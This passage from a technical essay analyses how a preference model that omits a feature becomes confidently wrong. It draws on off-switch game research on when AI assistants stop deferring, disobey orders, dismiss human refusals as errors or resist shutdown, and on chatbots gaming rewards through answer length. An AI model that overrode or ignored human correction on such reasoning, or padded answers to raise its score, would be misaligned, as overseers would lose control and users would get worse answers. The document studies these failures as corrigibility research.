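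Bayesian versions of the correction have the same limit. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) replaces the usual likelihood with one built from its slope and an estimate of how much that slope varies. The resulting posterior has the right width without a separate correction, but its intervals cover the best-fitting value, θ\*, at the advertised rate, and not necessarily the true value. Armstrong contrasts methods that accept the best-fitting value as their target with those that keep the original target and enlarge the model until it plausibly contains the truth. With an enlarged model, the interval must also allow for the largest plausible bias, and that allowance doesn't shrink with more data.

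### Doubt about the weights and noise in the ratings

When a model predicts the rating of a new answer, its error has two sources. After n ratings, for an answer whose thoroughness is t points from the average, the variance of the prediction error is

$$\frac{4}{n}\,t^2 + 4$$

The 4t²/n term is parameter uncertainty and vanishes as n grows. The remaining 4 is noise, which stays the same however many ratings people give. Machine learning researchers call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty.

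Leaving out accuracy affects both the noise estimate and the standard error on thoroughness, but only the effect on the noise estimate is permanent. A complete model would estimate the noise at 1. With 10,000 ratings, its standard error on thoroughness would be about 0.012, against 0.02 for the incomplete model. The incomplete model is therefore less certain with the same number of ratings, but it reaches the same precision with three times as many.

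With comparisons, leaving out a feature can make the standard error smaller. In an example with 10,000 random pairs of answers, where thoroughness and accuracy are uncorrelated, the complete model's standard error on thoroughness is about 0.028. Because of attenuation, the model without accuracy learns a weight of about 0.49 instead of the true 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.017. The smaller weight keeps the predicted probabilities closer to one half, where each comparison is most informative under the logit formula. Relative to the weight, the standard error is slightly larger than the complete model's, 3.4% against 2.8%. But a system that used only the standard error to judge its confidence would be more confident because of the omission, even though its estimate is about 30 standard errors from the true weight.

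A neural network's errors can also be mistaken for noise in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of ten networks on simulated data and used their disagreement to estimate parameter uncertainty. In one region, the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise. The networks missed the curve there in the same way, so their disagreement stayed low and their estimate of the noise rose. Nothing was missing from the inputs, and the networks could have represented the curve, but the regularization used to prevent overfitting kept them from learning it.

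Jiménez and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound. They also recommend checking for bias separately, through held-out validation or expert knowledge. For a missing feature, expert knowledge is more useful, because the wrong weight fits held-out ratings from the same source better than the right weight does.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes how far this criticism reaches. It proves that if a model's epistemic uncertainty is properly calibrated, its spread cannot encode bias, but it still defends models that meet this condition as locally trustworthy. It interprets Jiménez and colleagues as saying that nobody can estimate epistemic uncertainty globally. For a preference model with a missing feature, the proof supports the more cautious reading, because the spread leaves out the part of the error that is due to bias.

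A system that uses only its parameter uncertainty to decide how cautious to be therefore gets no warning of the missing feature. In the table above, the standard error falls by a factor of 100 while the unexplained variance stays at 4. Any sign of the missing feature is in that variance, but 4 is not obviously too high, since people who rated answers carelessly would produce the same figure. The system needs an outside standard for how much noise to expect before it can use its estimate of people's rationality as a warning.

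### How a model became sure that Alice didn't care

A model can become confidently wrong even when it allows for noise in a person's choices. Steinhardt and Evans show this with a simulation of Alice, who puts off a tedious task until the last of nine days. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which leaves it unchanged. If she works before the deadline, she later receives a reward R, minus a small penalty that grows with each day of delay. The two models they compare are given all of these values except R, which represents how much she cares about finishing and which they must infer.

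The model that treats her as rational apart from random slips also estimates how often she slips. Under this model, a person who cares enough should do the task on the first day, because waiting only adds to the penalty. Each day of waiting is therefore evidence that R is smaller than the cost of working, and after six days the model assigns this a very high probability.

The model that allows for procrastination adds the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives immediate effort so much extra weight that she always plans to start tomorrow. She could then wait even if she cares, so whether she cares is still uncertain under this model after six days.

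In the first model, not caring explained Alice's six days of waiting better than a high rate of slips did, because frequent slips would probably have produced a mixture of working and waiting. After she worked on the last day, no value of R could explain both the waiting and the work without a lot of noise, which is why the model no longer supported its earlier conclusion about R.

A missing explanation can thus produce false confidence at first, then noise once the data contain a choice that contradicts the wrong theory. Many datasets would end before that choice. Steinhardt and Evans expect most available data to be short snapshots of many people, with few long records of any one person. A system that saw only Alice's first six days would stay confident, and if it managed her calendar, it might have removed the task by day seven.

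The broader model did better here because it included the right explanation for her delay. Steinhardt and Evans didn't test a model that included several extra explanations but still lacked the right one.

### When the posterior fails to settle

Bayesian learning can fail to find the best hypothesis in a set that omits the true one, although statisticians often assume it will succeed. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this failure in a simple regression, even with sample sizes that would be ample for a correct model.

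In the main experiment, the outcome depended on four features, each with a weight of 0.1. The system chose between, and averaged over, linear models with 0 to 50 features, so one of the models had exactly the right features and weights. The only false assumption in the models was that the noise was equally large everywhere. In half of the data, chosen by coin toss, every feature and the outcome were exactly zero, with no noise. In the other half, the noise was twice the average.

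Although the noiseless points lie exactly on the correct line, the posterior moved towards models with more and more unnecessary features as data accumulated, and its predictions were poor. Grünwald and van Ommen measured overconfidence by dividing the actual squared error by the error that the system predicted, and the ratio was well above 1. The system recovered only with very large samples, and it needed even more data when the list went up to 100 features. When they gave every point the same level of noise, ordinary Bayesian learning did very well with either list.

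The problem arises because a Bayesian system predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and that average can behave unlike any one of them. Here, many complicated models agreed where all the features are zero and disagreed elsewhere. Their average gave narrow predictions where there was no noise and wide ones where there was a lot, so it matched the uneven noise better than the best single model could. Bayes' rule therefore gave the complicated models more weight, although each of them was poor at describing how the outcome depends on the features.

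Their repair, called SafeBayes, makes the system learn more slowly. It raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and at η = 0 the system learns nothing. To choose η, the method goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the ones before it. It scores the average performance of single hypotheses drawn from the posterior, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning scores their averaged prediction. The SafeBayes score therefore doesn't improve when the hypotheses' errors cancel out in the averaged prediction.

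In an illustration with 100 data points, the method chose a rate of about 0.4. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many points as it did with even noise, which Grünwald and van Ommen had expected because half the points carried little information. With a correct model, the method did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian learning.

No feature was missing in these experiments, so they are not direct evidence about omitted-variable bias. They are relevant because leaving out a feature can make noise uneven. If short answers are all about equally accurate and long ones range from excellent to careless, a model that omits accuracy as a feature will have small errors for short answers and large errors for long ones. A designer who then adds many irrelevant features could have the same problem. It is unclear how likely this is in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their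 data as "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether similar problems occur in real data.

A lower learning rate η doesn't correct omitted-variable bias either. In the running example with the noise variance wrongly fixed at 1, setting η to 0.25 doubles the standard error from 0.01 to 0.02, just as the sandwich formula does, but with a vague prior the posterior stays centred at 2.0. The 95% interval would reach the true weight only if η were lowered to about 0.0004, which would treat 10,000 ratings as if they were about four.

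Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the learning rate. A method that tunes the rate until the intervals have the advertised coverage tended to achieve the best coverage, but those intervals are again meant to cover the best-fitting value. In some examples, the misspecification was too severe for any method to overcome.

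### Conditions for confident error

With ratings, leaving out a feature makes a model confidently wrong about an included feature's weight when all of these conditions hold:

1. People care about the omitted feature.
2. In the data, the omitted feature is correlated with the included one after allowing for the other features in the model.
3. One value fits best, the prior doesn't rule it out, and the posterior settles on it. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments show that this can take far more data than a designer would expect.
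4. There are enough ratings to make the standard error small compared with the bias. In the running example, 16 are typically enough to put the true weight outside the 95% interval. If the correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the bias would be 0.1 and it would take about 1,900.
5. New data keep the same correlation. If later answers were thorough without being more accurate, the learned weight would start to fall.

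When a model learns from comparisons, the second condition isn't necessary for the size of a weight to be wrong. Attenuation makes the model confident in weights that are too small, even if the features are uncorrelated.

Leaving out a feature adds at most noise to the estimate of a weight in these cases:

- People give ratings, and the omitted feature is uncorrelated with every included one. In the running example with uncorrelated features, the standard error with 10,000 ratings is 0.022, where a complete model's would be 0.010.
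- People make comparisons, the omitted feature is unrelated to the included ones, and the system uses only the ratios between weights. Attenuation leaves those ratios intact.
- The omitted feature doesn't vary in the data. If every answer is equally accurate, leaving out accuracy has no effect on the thoroughness weight, though the model will misjudge answers once their accuracy begins to differ.
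- People don't care about the omitted feature, in which case leaving it out does no harm.

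## How a missing feature weakens the reason to defer

A confidently wrong system does limited damage if people can still overrule it. Some systems decide whether to allow this by comparing the expected value of acting on their own estimate with the expected value of leaving the decision to the person. A missing feature can distort both values, because it can leave the system with little uncertainty about a wrong estimate and make the person's sensible objections look like mistakes.

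### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced this comparison to a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering one action, which would be worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, which yields U. This includes disabling the off switch or denying the person a say in some other way.
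- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

The robot's only aim is to get the most value for the person, so it gains nothing from staying on for its own sake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game describes any situation in which a system can leave a decision to a human, such as an assistant that can either send an email or show its owner the draft.

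A person who never errs will approve the action if U is positive and refuse it if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose on the basis of the average, and gets either E[U] by acting or 0 by switching off. The difference is what it gains by waiting:

$$\text{gain from waiting} = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision.

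Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 1, so it sees a 16% chance that the action would do harm. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. The value of waiting is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability below a given point. This comes to 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, so the gain from waiting is 0.083. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the gain is only 0.004. Halving the robot's doubt has removed about 95% of its reason to wait.

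### Allowing for human error

When the gain from waiting is small, even a few human mistakes can wipe it out. The simplest way to include them, which Wängberg and colleagues use, is to give the person a fixed probability ε of choosing the wrong option. Let G be the gain from waiting for a person who never errs. If the mean μ is positive, G is the expected harm that such a person would prevent, and μ + G is the expected value of the good actions they would approve. A person who errs with probability ε prevents only a fraction 1 − ε of the harm and blocks a fraction ε of the good. Waiting is therefore better than acting when

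$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G > \varepsilon\,(\mu + G), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{\mu+2G}$$

If the robot's belief about an action's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot should wait as long as the person errs less than about 7% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the limit is about 0.4%, and few people are that reliable.

A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used the noisily rational person of the Bradley-Terry model, who errs mostly on close calls. In the notation used so far (theirs is the inverse), their condition for waiting simplifies to

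$$\beta > \frac{2|\mu|}{\sigma^2}$$

With a mean of 1, β must be above 2 if the standard deviation is 1, and above 8 if it is 0.5. When β is exactly at the limit, the person's overall error rate equals the robot's probability that its best guess is wrong. So under these assumptions the robot should wait whenever the person would be wrong less often than it would. The person's highest acceptable error rate is 16% with a standard deviation of 1 and 2.3% with 0.5. Both are higher than the limits for fixed errors, but halving the standard deviation still cuts the limit to about a seventh.

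A robot that is certain about U has reason to defer only to a person who never errs. Refusing to defer to anyone else can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. But their analysis assumes that the robot's beliefs match the real distribution of U, and they left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

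### Confidence around a wrong value

The running example shows how a missing feature can affect this game. The result is derived from the game's assumptions, not from an experiment.

Suppose the assistant whose preference model omits accuracy has learned from ratings and is considering adding material to an answer. The material adds one point of thoroughness, takes reading time worth 1.5 points, and makes the answer no more accurate. Its true value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The assistant has learned a weight of 2.0 on thoroughness, so it estimates the value at 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5. Its uncertainty about that estimate is the standard error of the weight, which is 2 divided by the square root of the number of ratings.

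| Ratings | Standard deviation of the belief | Gain from waiting for a person who never errs | Highest fixed error rate at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.198 | 22% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 7.1% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.42% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The error limit depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so the rows for 16 and 64 ratings repeat the 7% and 0.4% calculated above. After 100 ratings, an assistant that follows this rule would ask first only if it expected the person to err less than once in a thousand decisions, even though anyone who refused the extra material would be right.

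In this example, the assistant with the missing feature stops asking while it is wrong about whether the extra material is worth the time. An assistant with the complete model would stop asking even sooner, but it would correctly conclude that the material isn't worth the time and leave it out, so the person would have nothing to veto.

Omitted-variable bias can make a system more willing to ask. If the extra reading time were worth 2.1 points, a complete model would value the addition at −1.1, while a model that omits accuracy would value it at −0.1. The second estimate is closer to zero, so a system using it would have more reason to check with the person. Bias reduces the reason to wait when it moves the estimate further from zero, and it does the most harm when it also gives the estimate the wrong sign.

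A designer could try to keep the system cautious by making it more uncertain than the data justify. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this does strengthen the incentive to defer, but in their simulations the robot produced the most value when its variance matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Vetoes that look like mistakes

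A missing feature also affects how the system interprets a refusal. This can happen even if the learned weight correctly predicts an action's average value.

Suppose the assistant now offers to replace an answer with another from the same source as its training data. The new answer is one point more thorough, and its extra reading time again reduces its value by 1.5. In this data, answers that are one point more thorough are on average 0.5 points more accurate, so the average replacement is worth 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5. The assistant, which gives thoroughness a weight of 2.0, also gets 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

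The value of individual replacements varies a lot, though. If the pairs are otherwise random, the difference in accuracy has a variance of 1.5. Each point of accuracy is worth 2, so the true value of a replacement has a standard deviation of about 2.4, and about 42% of replacements would leave the person worse off. A person who can judge accuracy and never errs would refuse exactly those.

After 10,000 ratings, the assistant is almost certain that every such replacement is worth 0.5. It can't represent the reason for a refusal, so it counts each refusal as an error. It calculates that people are wrong 42% of the time and that waiting for their decision would lower the average value per replacement by 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. In fact, waiting would raise the average by about 0.75, from 0.5 to about 1.25.

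Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a formula that helps to explain the discrepancy. For a normal belief, it splits the gain from waiting into two parts:

$$\text{gain} = \sigma^2 \times (\text{average slope}) - |\mu| \times P(\text{correction})$$

The slope is how much the person's probability of approving the action rises with each unit of U. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The part after the minus sign is the loss from waiting if corrections were unrelated to U, for example if lightning sometimes struck the off switch. The part before the minus sign is the benefit of having a person decide, since a person's choices depend on U.

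Leaving out a feature can change every part of this formula. The assistant's mean μ is right for these replacements, but it was wrong for the longer version of the answer. The variance σ² shrinks as data accumulate, whether or not the model is right. The slope looks flatter because people's decisions depend partly on accuracy, which the assistant's estimate of U leaves out. Corrections become more common because people object for reasons that the assistant's model omits. The assistant therefore treats a refusal prompted by a factual error much like a random event.

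A single refusal barely changes the assistant's estimate. In the earlier example of the longer answer, after 100 ratings, consider an assistant that assumes people err 5% of the time. If a person refuses the addition, Bayes' rule gives an 89% probability that the refusal was a mistake. The estimated value falls only from 0.50 to 0.44, so the assistant would go ahead if it could still act.

Many refusals of the replacement answers wouldn't necessarily help either. If the assistant learned from them, it would find that people approve 58% of such replacements and correctly conclude that a typical one is worth making, but it couldn't learn which ones to avoid.

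Adam Gleave gives a simpler example in a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning them. An AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may not change its mind when the person asks for chocolate, because it might attribute the request to a cognitive bias against admitting to such plain tastes. If it were still unsure, the same request could persuade it.

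Designers have some choice about how a system responds to objections it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate the person's rationality, β, together with the weights, so a correction that fits none of its hypotheses leads to a very low β. The robot then learns almost nothing about the weights and in effect ignores the correction. For a robot that works near people and receives occasional corrections, they suggest that dismissing such input and carrying on may be appropriate. When a person and a robot share a task, they suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification. A low β can therefore lead to either less deference or more.

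### A theorem that requires the right features

Milli and colleagues studied a setting in which a person orders a robot to take one of several actions in each round. The robot sees the order, updates its estimate of the person's preferences, and is then free to take any of the actions. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but is only noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. For most of the analysis, the rounds are independent, so the robot's action in one round doesn't affect the choices available in the next.

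The robot's obedience and autonomy advantage were measured in each round. Obedience is how often the robot takes the ordered action, and autonomy advantage is how much more its own choice is worth, on average, than the ordered action.

The first theorem in "Should Robots Be Obedient?" is that a robot with a correct model never loses, in expectation, by using its own judgement. The best policy is to average the weights over the posterior, given all the orders so far, and take the action with the highest value under those average weights. Because value is linear in the weights, this action also has the highest expected value. The ordered action is one of the options, so the robot's choice can't be worse in expectation, and its autonomy advantage is never negative.

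A robot must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage over one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues show that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person is imperfect, a robot whose estimate converges to the true weights eventually follows only the optimal orders and reaches the largest possible advantage. When the person makes more mistakes, this final advantage is larger but takes longer to reach because the orders are weaker evidence about the weights.

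The theorem takes its expectation over the robot's posterior, so it guarantees a benefit to the person only if that posterior is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this criticism of both the theorem and the similar result for the off-switch game. If the robot has the wrong reward function or prior, its posterior won't converge to the truth, and disobeying can make the person worse off. Carey demonstrates this with small games in which a programming error gives part of the reward the wrong sign. A missing feature also gives the robot the wrong reward function.

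A robot that models human preferences with too few features may be unable to follow some orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind will take the ordered action only if some possible set of weights would make it the best one. Suppose an assistant scores answers only on thoroughness and must choose among three, which score 1, 2 and 3. The user orders the middle one because only that one is accurate. A positive weight on thoroughness favours the answer that scores 3, and a negative weight favours the answer that scores 1. No weight makes the middle answer the single best choice, so the assistant will choose another even if the user keeps repeating the order.

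### What happened when simulated robots lacked features

Milli and colleagues then tested misspecified robots in simulation, varying how many features the robot's model contained. At the start of each episode, they drew a weight for each of 10 features from a standard normal distribution. In each round, they drew the features of 10 actions from the same distribution. The simulated person was noisily rational, with β = 0.5 in the notation used here. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, picking those that made the orders so far most probable, and took the best action under that estimate.

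Robots with missing features obeyed less than a robot with the correct model, and their autonomy advantage could be negative. When it was negative, the person would have been better off with a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than the robot with the correct model. Their advantage was still positive, and it converged to the maximum because their hypothesis space contained the true weights.

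These results are often relevant to omitted features, but they are not evidence about omitted-variable bias. The simulated features were independent, so the missing ones could not distort the relative weights of the rest. With enough orders, the estimated weights on the remaining features would settle at the true weights times a common factor. Milli and colleagues also prove that this scaling is harmless here. A maximum-likelihood robot that assumes the wrong β gets weights that are all too large or too small by the same factor, so it takes the same actions as it would with the right β.

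The harm in the simulation therefore came from the value that the robot could not see. This loss can be calculated for a robot that has seen enough orders to learn the weights on its own features. With 9 of the 10 features, the actions it picks are worth on average about 95% as much as the best available ones. With 5, they are worth about 69% as much, and more data can't raise that figure. Obeying is better for the person if their orders lead to more valuable actions than the robot would pick itself. It therefore takes fewer missing features to make obeying the better choice when the person is careful than when they are careless.

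If the missing features were correlated with the included ones, the robot would learn the wrong weights for the included features. This could make its choices worse, especially if the correlations later changed. But while the correlations lasted, the included features would help the robot predict the missing ones, as thoroughness helps predict accuracy in the running example. The simulation can't show which effect would be larger in a real system.

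The simulation by Milli and colleagues also can't show whether a robot obeys less because it becomes more certain. They write that misspecification can make a robot "overconfident and in turn less obedient than it should be", but their simulated robot had no measure of confidence. After every order, it made a single best estimate of the weights and acted as though that estimate were certain. The simulation supports the claim that missing features reduce obedience, but the claim that they do so by making the robot more certain rests on the off-switch game and the derivation above.

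A robot with a full posterior could behave differently, even though the best action in this setting depends only on the posterior's average. A new order shifts a wide posterior more, so it has more influence on an uncertain robot. The actions of a robot with a full posterior can also change with its assumption about β. If it assumes people are more erratic than they are, it gives their orders too little weight against its prior. A missing feature can cause this mistake by making reasonable choices look random. The maximum-likelihood robot avoids this problem, which Milli and colleagues see as a reason to prefer it to the theoretically optimal one.

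The maximum-likelihood robot obeys its first order as long as some weights would make the ordered action best, provided that the designer allows the weights to be large enough. No other robot of this type is more obedient to a first order, and Milli and colleagues use this initial obedience to build a test for missing features. The robot becomes less obedient as it learns.

### Why switching off is not guaranteed

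A system can have reason not to defer even when its list of features is complete. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes two such cases, one in which the system doesn't value the information it would get from a person, and another in which it values the information but doesn't fully trust it.

Neth explains the problem of trust by adapting an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant called Rob decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 18. In Neth's version, Rob is more confident and thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5.

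Suppose there is a small chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she wants. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth calculates that Rob should book without asking if this chance is above about 1.2%. The formula for a fixed error rate gives the same limit here, and a limit of 31% for Russell's version. For any chance of a misleading answer, there is some level of confidence at which Rob should book without asking.

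Neth also separates deferring from learning. If Rob defers, it does what Alice says, but if it only listens, it can hear her refuse and book anyway. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. A system can therefore be willing to hear objections and never act on them. Milli and colleagues' robots only listen in this sense, since they always hear the order and then decide for themselves, whereas a robot that waits in the off-switch game leaves the decision to the human.

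One reply is that a system should not defer to people who are likely to be wrong. Neth accepts this when the system has a reasonable prior, but argues that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If human answers can mislead, the designer has to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. When a feature is missing, the prior gives no probability to people's true preferences, so the system can follow the rule correctly and still override people who are right.

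The other failure Neth describes occurs in systems that don't simply maximize expected value. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a system that follows one may avoid free information because it could be misleading. A system that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse information. Neth thinks this would apply to many real systems, because exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general. These arguments are about what could happen under particular assumptions, and Neth doesn't estimate how often it would.

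### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and found that a robot can have reason not to wait even for a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, an assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running it has these values:

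| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code it has. The user then does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. Legacy code can at worst fail harmlessly, so the assistant gains little by asking about it.

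Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side's information adds nothing to what the other side knows, the better-informed side can make every decision. The assistant can therefore always wait if the person is better informed, and never needs to wait if it is better informed itself. An assistant whose model omits accuracy appears to be in the second case once it has become sure of its weights. By its own model, the person has nothing left to contribute, even though the person can see that an answer is false.

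Giving people more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file example, the user first sees only whether the system is version 1 or 2, and the best policy is for the assistant to ask every time. When the user can see the full version number, the best policy is to ask about only one of two kinds of code, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can also defer less when it has less information, or when it can send a larger but still limited set of messages.

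Deferring less produces the most value in these games, but Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may not include everything the person cares about. If the payoffs leave out something important, the policy with the highest payoff may not be the best one for the person.

### More rounds, costly questions and several agents

Freedman and Gleave examine three other assumptions behind the original result: the game lasts one round, the person is rational, and asking carries no penalty. In a game with many rounds, a robot told to switch off after proposing a bad action may prefer to stay on and do nothing, so that it can propose a better action in the next round. They show that this problem goes away if the person can also say "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game.

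The burden of asking questions is harder to avoid, because people have to stop and think about each proposal. A household robot that asked permission to pick up every mug would be useless. When the gain from waiting is small, even a slight burden can outweigh it. In the running example, after 64 ratings the assistant expects to gain only 0.002 points by asking about the longer answer. If it subtracted 0.01 points for each interruption, it wouldn't ask even a person who never made mistakes.

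The result for a single robot may also not hold for a group. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show that agents that would each accept correction on their own can resist it collectively, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions that guarantee a CIRL system will shut down when an attentive person would certainly ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown and that the system knows what the person observes. An assistant that cannot represent accuracy fails the second condition whenever a user notices a factual error. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the assistant will shut down when asked, though it still might.

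## What happens when a system acts on an incomplete model

An assistant that has stopped asking for permission does whatever its preference model scores highest. In the running example, the wrong thoroughness weight of 2.0 predicted ratings better than the true weight of 1.0, because thorough answers in the training data were also more accurate. That advantage disappears when the assistant starts changing answers to raise their scores, because making an answer more thorough doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The assistant can then make answers worse while its model predicts improvement.

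### Why a good predictor can be a bad guide to action

The assistant can make an answer one point more thorough in several ways, and its model can't tell them apart:

| How the answer gains a point of thoroughness | Change in accuracy | Gain the model predicts | True change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant picks a more thorough answer from the training source | +0.5 on average | +2.0 | +2.0 |
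| It adds correct material | 0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| It pads the answer with unchecked material | −0.8 | +2.0 | −0.6 |

Each added point of thoroughness raises the true value by one point, and each point of accuracy gained or lost changes it by two. Padding therefore does harm whenever it lowers accuracy by more than half a point for each point of thoroughness it adds. The assistant's uncertainty estimate does not reflect this risk of harm. After 10,000 ratings, the standard error of its weight on thoroughness is 0.02, so the true effect of padding is 130 standard errors below the predicted effect.

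An assistant can aim for high scores without making this error. Suppose it picks the most thorough of ten answers from the training source. If both features are normally distributed, its choice is on average 1.54 points above the mean for thoroughness and 0.77 for accuracy. The true value is on average 3.1 points above the mean, as the model predicts, because choosing among existing answers preserves the relationship between thoroughness and accuracy. Padding changes that relationship.

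*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem of unmeasured confounders, which are factors missing from the data that influence both an action and its reward. With such a confounder, the relationship between action and reward in historical data no longer gives the effect of taking the action. In the running example, the confounder could be the writer's care. A thorough answer is evidence that its writer was careful, but adding paragraphs to a careless answer doesn't make its writer careful.

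Correcting the thoroughness weight wouldn't stop the padding. With a weight of 1.0, the model would still predict a gain of 1.0 where there is a loss of 0.6.

New ratings would help if people can judge accuracy. Their ratings of padded answers would fall by 0.6 for each point of thoroughness, so a model trained only on those answers would learn a weight of −0.6 on thoroughness. But if the team adds 1,000 of these ratings to the 10,000 it already has, and both sets have the same averages and the same spread of thoroughness, the weight falls only to about 1.8 and the assistant keeps padding its answers.

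Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a similar shift on real text. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated people who give truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following 3/4. They trained each reward model on 15,000 comparisons without the scores, so it had to infer both qualities from the text. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training, then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

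| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs like the training data | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered performance by less than two percentage points on familiar pairs and almost seven on conflicting ones. The conflicting pairs were harder even for the model trained with no correlation, so only part of the gap between the rows comes from the training data. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the value in the third column. Neither quality was strictly an omitted feature, because the text contains information about both, but the training data had few examples that could separate them.

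### Length in chatbot training

Chatbot developers meet this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons, then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for a chatbot to raise its score without giving better answers.

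To measure how much of RLHF's benefit could come from length, Singhal and colleagues tested a reward based only on length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this reward reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the earlier stage of training, in which the chatbot imitates example answers. Evaluations can also be biased toward longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues controlled for length in AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, its agreement with rankings from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

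*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tracked answer length in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A standard training method increased the model's average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Its quality gains were comparable to the standard method's or larger, so the extra length added little or no quality.

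A reward model's length bias can favor either verbose or concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did worse when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, scored 56.2% on verbose solutions and 81.2% on concise ones. After a correction for length, its accuracy on verbose solutions rose to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell to 46.6%, no better than guessing, which suggests that its earlier accuracy on those solutions depended on their length.

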